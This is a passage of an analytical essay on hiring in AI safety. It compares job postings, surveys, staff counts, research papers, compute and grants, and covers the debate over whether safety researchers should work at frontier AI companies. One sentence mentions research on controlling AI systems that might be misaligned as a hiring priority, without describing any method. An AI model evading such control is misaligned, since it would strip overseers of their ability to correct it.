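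The evidence on leadership is harder to reconcile. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told 80,000 Hours that research managers were scarce but often did not need to be great researchers themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) suggests project managers and executive coaches as candidates. Consistent with this, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found few research tags on leadership jobs. But the supervisors in MATS's interviews have to teach research as well as manage people. An executive coach could take over the meetings and career advice, freeing some of a senior researcher's time, but probably could not judge whether a junior researcher's experiment was worth running.

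Employers' answers about governance jobs are more specific than the "policy" tag on job boards. In 2023, every organisation interviewed for *Some talent needs in AI governance* wanted people to develop policy. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make rules. They also wanted people who could work with opponents and accept partial victories. Job boards use the "policy" tag for jobs that involve this work, but also for jobs that require none of these skills.

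### Who asked, and who answered

The surveys are only partly independent because they drew on overlapping groups of people and organisations. The 2017, 2018 and 2019 surveys centred on the same annual gathering, and each included three respondents from 80,000 Hours itself. MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a major funder, took part every time. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Kidd's views matched those of other leaders, but he had helped edit both MATS studies, so he was not an entirely new source. Getting answers from outside the core group is difficult. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) had 25 responses from people at an invitation-only forum but only seven from a wider group of organisations.

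Many of the organisations asking the questions also train or advise job seekers. BlueDot found that the biggest barrier for capable people was a lack of context, then recommended its own free 30-hour course. Its advice has some outside support, since its courses were the most often recommended preparation in the 2025 survey. MATS runs fellowships and found that fellowships are crucial in hiring. But it also reported that three months is often too short to judge a researcher and that fellows are badly placed to get product jobs at AI companies. These last two findings are more convincing because they don't help MATS promote its programme.

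A more basic doubt is whether managers hire the people they say they want. In a 2005 study, the sociologists Pager and Quillian asked employers about a hypothetical applicant with a criminal record, then compared their answers with whether the same employers had called back testers posing as job seekers. They found no association, and other researchers have often cited the result as proof that such surveys don't predict behaviour. Brauer, Day and Hammond showed in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* that the study was too small to reliably detect even a strong association, and their reanalysis could not rule one out. The study therefore gives little reason to dismiss what AI safety employers say, but it doesn't show that their answers are accurate either.

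There are some hints of a gap between what employers say they want and whom they hire. In 2018 leaders said that involvement in effective altruism mattered less in hiring than ability and judgement. In 2026, five people involved in hiring told the interviewers for *New talent is coming to AI safety* that employers tested applicants' values partly through their familiarity with the community, such as the events they had attended and their vocabulary. Employers also told Barnes that they struggled to find people with policy experience. Yet a public health specialist with a long career in government, commenting on the 2026 study, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work. These accounts come from different people in different years, so they can't show that any one employer contradicted itself. Testing that would require asking employers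 what they want and then recording whom they hire.

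## Do postings match research output, staffing and budgets?

Postings and surveys both rely on what employers say, whether to applicants or to interviewers. Staff numbers, publications and spending show what organisations have done, so they provide a test of how far hiring reflects research priorities. But they can differ from postings for ordinary reasons, even when an employer is sincere.

Job postings don't match staffing levels mainly because they reflect growth and turnover rather than team size. If a team of N people wants to grow by a fraction g in a year and expects a fraction a to leave, it needs about N × (g + a) recruits. A team of 40 that loses a quarter of its staff and doesn't grow would advertise ten jobs, while a team of ten that loses nobody and grows by half would advertise only five. A team of 100 with no departures and no plans to grow would advertise none.

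*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within one week in February 2026. Joe Benton announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). A move like this can produce two postings, one for the new job and one for the replacement, without adding anyone to the field.

Different kinds of work also need different numbers of people. The Alignment Research Center did theoretical work with two researchers, whereas Anthropic needs enough analysts to share on-call duty. An employer may want more people than it can find. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company had about 400 staff, but its author believed that OpenAI would have loved to hire more.

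### Who already works on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Non-technical work therefore seems to have grown faster, which fits the rise in policy postings after mid-2023. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and the American centre account for 85 of the 489 non-technical staff on the author's list.

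But organisations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 of the 489, nearly three times the total estimated for 2022. Some of these organisations have grown, but the 2022 estimate probably missed others. The 80,000 Hours job board has the same problem, because its staff also got better at finding jobs to list as the field grew.

The individual figures are rough. An AI search tool helped find the organisations, and their staff numbers are estimates based on their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at a Berkeley centre counted about 18 technical staff there, not the 10 listed, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The list is still useful for a rough comparison with the job board's postings from 2023 to 2026.

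| Employer | Share of listed staff, 2025 | Share of job-board postings, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 6.6% (75 of 1,134) | 5.9% (215 of 3,654) |
| Anthropic | 3.5% (40 of 1,134) | 6.9% (253 of 3,654) |

The institute's share of postings is close to its share of staff, but Anthropic's is about twice as large. Information security jobs explain part of the difference, since nearly half of Anthropic's postings on the board had that tag and the staff list mostly covers research. Without postings tagged information security, Anthropic's share of postings falls to about 4.6%. The rest of the difference could come from growth, turnover or an undercount of Anthropic's staff.

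Safety hiring can increase without safety becoming a higher priority. The staff list implies that the number of people working on technical safety grew by 21% a year, while one reader guessed that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40%. If both are right, safety's share of the people working on AI is shrinking even though the number of safety vacancies is rising.

### Papers and vacancies by topic

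The best classification of company research by topic is more than two years old. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the topic it fits best. Ways of improving human feedback made up 39%, interpretability 24%, robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) 13% and safety evaluations 11%.

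The table below combines the study's topics into three groups that roughly match Anthropic's teams and compares them with Anthropic's openings on 7 March 2026. It leaves out the ten openings in policy and societal impacts because the study covered only technical research.

| Kind of work | Papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Anthropic openings, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 59 of 80 (74%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
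| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 80 (11%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Robustness, unlearning and safeguards | 12 of 80 (15%) | 22 of 33 (67%) |

The papers make alignment look like the top priority, while the job openings point to safeguards. The dates and companies differ, so some of the gap could be a real change. Most of it probably exists because safeguards jobs, such as deciding whether conversations about uranium are dangerous, don't usually produce papers.

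Evidence from the same years supports this. In 2022 DeepMind advertised for researchers to work on human oversight and interpretability, and those two subjects account for 50 of the 80 papers. OpenAI was also hiring engineers to detect abuse, but their work hardly appears in the papers. Research postings therefore seem to be a fair guide to research topics, but papers are a poor check on the rest of safety hiring. They also can't be used to check the companies' demand for information security, because Delaney and colleagues left out work on protecting models from theft.

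Postings can also show a new topic before it appears in papers. The study found no papers from the three companies on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, but by July 2026 control was one of the five areas in which Google DeepMind's safety team most wanted new people.

Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict which subjects companies would continue to neglect, by asking whether the work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. One such subject was "safety by design", which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs about their behaviour. They expected it to progress slowly without outside money. It has since received some, which company postings alone would not show. In 2026, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on safety by design, obtained more than $200 million from the Canadian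 and German governments.

Companies also keep some research private, since publishing a safety method may reveal something useful to competitors or help attackers get around it. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Comparisons of research output also depend on the measure. In the same study, Google DeepMind had 969 papers on generative AI and Anthropic had 62, but Anthropic's safety and reliability research had more citations.

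### Google DeepMind's estimate of its own productivity

In the February 2025 hiring announcement, Rohin Shah estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had produced fewer. He thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than his own at Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as his before people started to leave. By these estimates, Google DeepMind produced the most papers per person.

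Shah called this a "very dumb baseline" and warned that it ignored all unpublished work and the quality of papers. He was also recruiting and responding to the complaint that Google's bureaucracy stifled research. He admitted that he naturally preferred his team's work because he had so much influence over it.

The staff list only weakly supports his conclusion. It includes 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, so if both produced the same number of papers, Google DeepMind's output per person would be a third higher. That advantage would disappear if Google DeepMind actually had 40 people. The number of papers is uncertain too. The outside researchers whom Shah's team had supervised in the previous year produced about 25 papers. Counting those papers as Google DeepMind's without counting the researchers as part of the team would overstate its productivity.

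### Computing power and grants

Spending should be a better guide to priorities than job postings, but little of it is public. In September 2026, Anthropic released some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

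Safety's share of Anthropic's vacancies was probably somewhat higher. The 33 technical safety openings in March would be about 8% of the 393 jobs that one site counted in May. But these percentages aren't directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's vacancies were in sales and other business functions, and reviewing conversations takes many people but relatively little computing power.

A safety team with a low share of computing power isn't necessarily short of it. Shah said in 2025 that computing power wasn't holding back any of his team's projects, and guessed that a small percentage increase in people would help about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. Anthropic's figure also covers only one week and depends on what the company classed as safety. Regular figures would be more informative, especially if outsiders checked them. Anthropic says it plans to give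 independent evaluators enough access to do this.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, and 68% of this money went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026). By comparison, evaluations made up only 11% of the companies' papers, and organisations that specialise in evaluations employ about 16% of the technical staff on the 2025 list. A funder may concentrate on a subject because others neglect it, so its grants needn't match vacancies.

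One year of grants can also be unrepresentative. Manifund (2026), a grants website, notes that the same funder later gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, two and a half times the total technical grants recorded for 2024. That grant was missing from the funder's public database, as was a $160 million grant to another organisation. The database shows $324.3 million for the whole AI fund in 2025, yet the funder says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and developing the field.

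Other funding data are too broad to compare with vacancies by topic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, gave roughly $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about 86% of this went to AI, but treated AI as a single cause.

### Do ethics and safety researchers work together?

The postings suggest that ethics and safety are separate professions in some organisations and one technical occupation in others. Co-authorship is an independent check on this, because people who write a paper together have usually worked together, whatever their job titles.

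For their co-authorship study, Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Only 9.5% of the selected papers were mixed, with keywords from both lists. The researchers classified authors in the same way and mapped the links between the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group, and that the overall figure was 83.1%. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a link between the groups is counted in each group's percentage but only once in the total. For every 100 links among safety researchers, the two group percentages imply 77 among ethics researchers and 36 between the groups, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, are within a group.

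The numbers fit exactly when links to mixed authors are excluded, so the calculation seems to have left out those authors, who were 51% of the people in the network. Among the rest, the separation is large, since random collaboration would put only about half of the links within a group. But the "over 80% of collaborations" figure covers only people who had never used the other field's vocabulary, and they were always likely to work within their own group.

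The share of mixed authors probably overstates contact between research areas, because someone with ten papers on deception and one that mentions fairness would count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and concluded that contact between the groups depended on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this pattern comes from the shape of the network. Their evidence on distance is stronger, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

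These results are consistent with the separate teams at Google DeepMind, but also with Rismani and Moon's finding that some technical researchers work on both fairness and alignment. The division was not always so sharp in publications. *AI safety* (2020), a statistical survey of the field, treated ethics and policy as branches of AI safety.

### Safety hiring as publicity

Critics suspect that some safety hiring is safety washing, done partly for show. Companies do have an incentive to do this. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to attract customers and talented staff, and a company that looks responsible may also find it easier to argue against regulation. Job postings are an easy way to build that reputation, since a company can advertise a safety job without filling it or listening to the person it hires.

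Shah replied in 2025 that when DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, almost the only organisations working on AGI safety were the Future of Humanity Institute and the group that became MIRI. An interest in the subject hurt the founders' reputations, he argued, so they had no reason to fake it. DeepMind had also supported a dedicated safety team since 2016, which meant paying for machine learning researchers and computers, both of which are expensive. Shah also pointed out that the Frontier Safety Framework had needed approval from many parts of Google, which would not have agreed if they thought the subject was a joke.

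This is good evidence about the founders' original motives, but weaker evidence about the motives of DeepMind's owner, Google, which answers to shareholders. A company can also start a safety team out of conviction and later find it useful for publicity, and its postings would look the same whether or not that happened. Shah thought the more realistic worry was that urgent business would push safety aside.

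Better evidence would come from actions that cost the company money, such as doing research that doesn't improve products or attract attention, or giving up revenue on a safety team's advice. OpenAI's decision to scrap its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026 is stronger evidence than any job posting. Transformer approved of the decision but argued that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. Outsiders would also need to know how many advertised safety jobs companies filled, how long the people they hired stayed, and how often managers overruled them.

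Benton, who left Anthropic, describes former colleagues there as sincere and in many cases terrified of what they are building, which doesn't support the crudest version of the charge. In Benton's account, the problem is that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Sincere researchers can still do work that their employer values mainly for reasons other than safety.

### Should people take these jobs?

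By November 2026, people who agreed that AI might be catastrophic disagreed about whether to work on alignment at the companies building it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as losing allies who had helped create it. If critics of such work are right, a job posting for an alignment researcher may signal faster AI development as much as greater safety.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety staff at those companies to quit. He acknowledged that they have information and resources that nobody else has, but argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and that the companies mainly wanted the next model to be easier to release. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero and was inviting these people to join organisations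 like it.

The critics' best evidence is historical. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" are no longer clearly distinct. Several of them developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings), which OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

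Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it if OpenAI had trained the model on good examples of dialogue. The ratings show that human feedback made models more useful, but not how long companies would have taken to find a substitute. The essay doesn't claim with confidence that the faster progress was bad for the world. But human feedback was also the largest subject in the companies' safety papers, so the overlap between safety and commercial value isn't a minor exception.

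The main argument for staying at an AI company depends on what happens if nobody stops the race. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks people should also prepare for not getting one. In that case, the companies that care most about alignment would need to be ahead of the others and spend their lead on alignment research before releasing anything superintelligent, which they could do well only with good alignment teams. Alexander therefore opposes "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that such companies must stop and their employees must quit whatever competitors do.

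In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the need for a backup plan Alexander's strongest point, but thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and that in moderation this probably helps the backup plan too. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) is more hostile to the backup plan itself. It compares the plan to an openly domineering one, because in both, people who believe they are the good ones build dangerous AI first.

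Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that the companies have plenty of talented applicants, so refusing a job only gives it to someone who cares less about existential risk. Halberstadt added that an insider can steer research towards methods that might work on much more capable systems, and can resign publicly later if necessary. Applicants were advised to announce in advance what would make them leave, so that friends could hold them to it.

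One reader, RationalElf, argued that if an equally good person would take the job, a worried researcher could leave it to them and do something else. But RationalElf doubted that an equally good person would be available, because some alignment jobs at leading companies seemed to go unfilled or to weaker candidates. RationalElf also suggested that METR probably reduced risk more per person than most companies' alignment teams. Halberstadt answered that the replacement might be equally talented but would work on whatever helped the employer release its current model. Halberstadt added that the advice was for people who would otherwise have ordinary software jobs, and that anyone with a good safety job elsewhere should keep it.

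Hiring data can test only part of this disagreement. On one specialist job board, alignment and interpretability jobs stayed online about twice as long as post-training jobs. This is weak evidence that alignment and interpretability jobs are harder to fill, and it does not show whether the second-best candidate would have chosen different research. Halberstadt also admitted having no clear answer to the harder objection that the argument about replacements would justify taking jobs that make AI more capable.

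Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it exchanged and revised their arguments in private before publishing them in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). They reported that their positions had moved much closer together.
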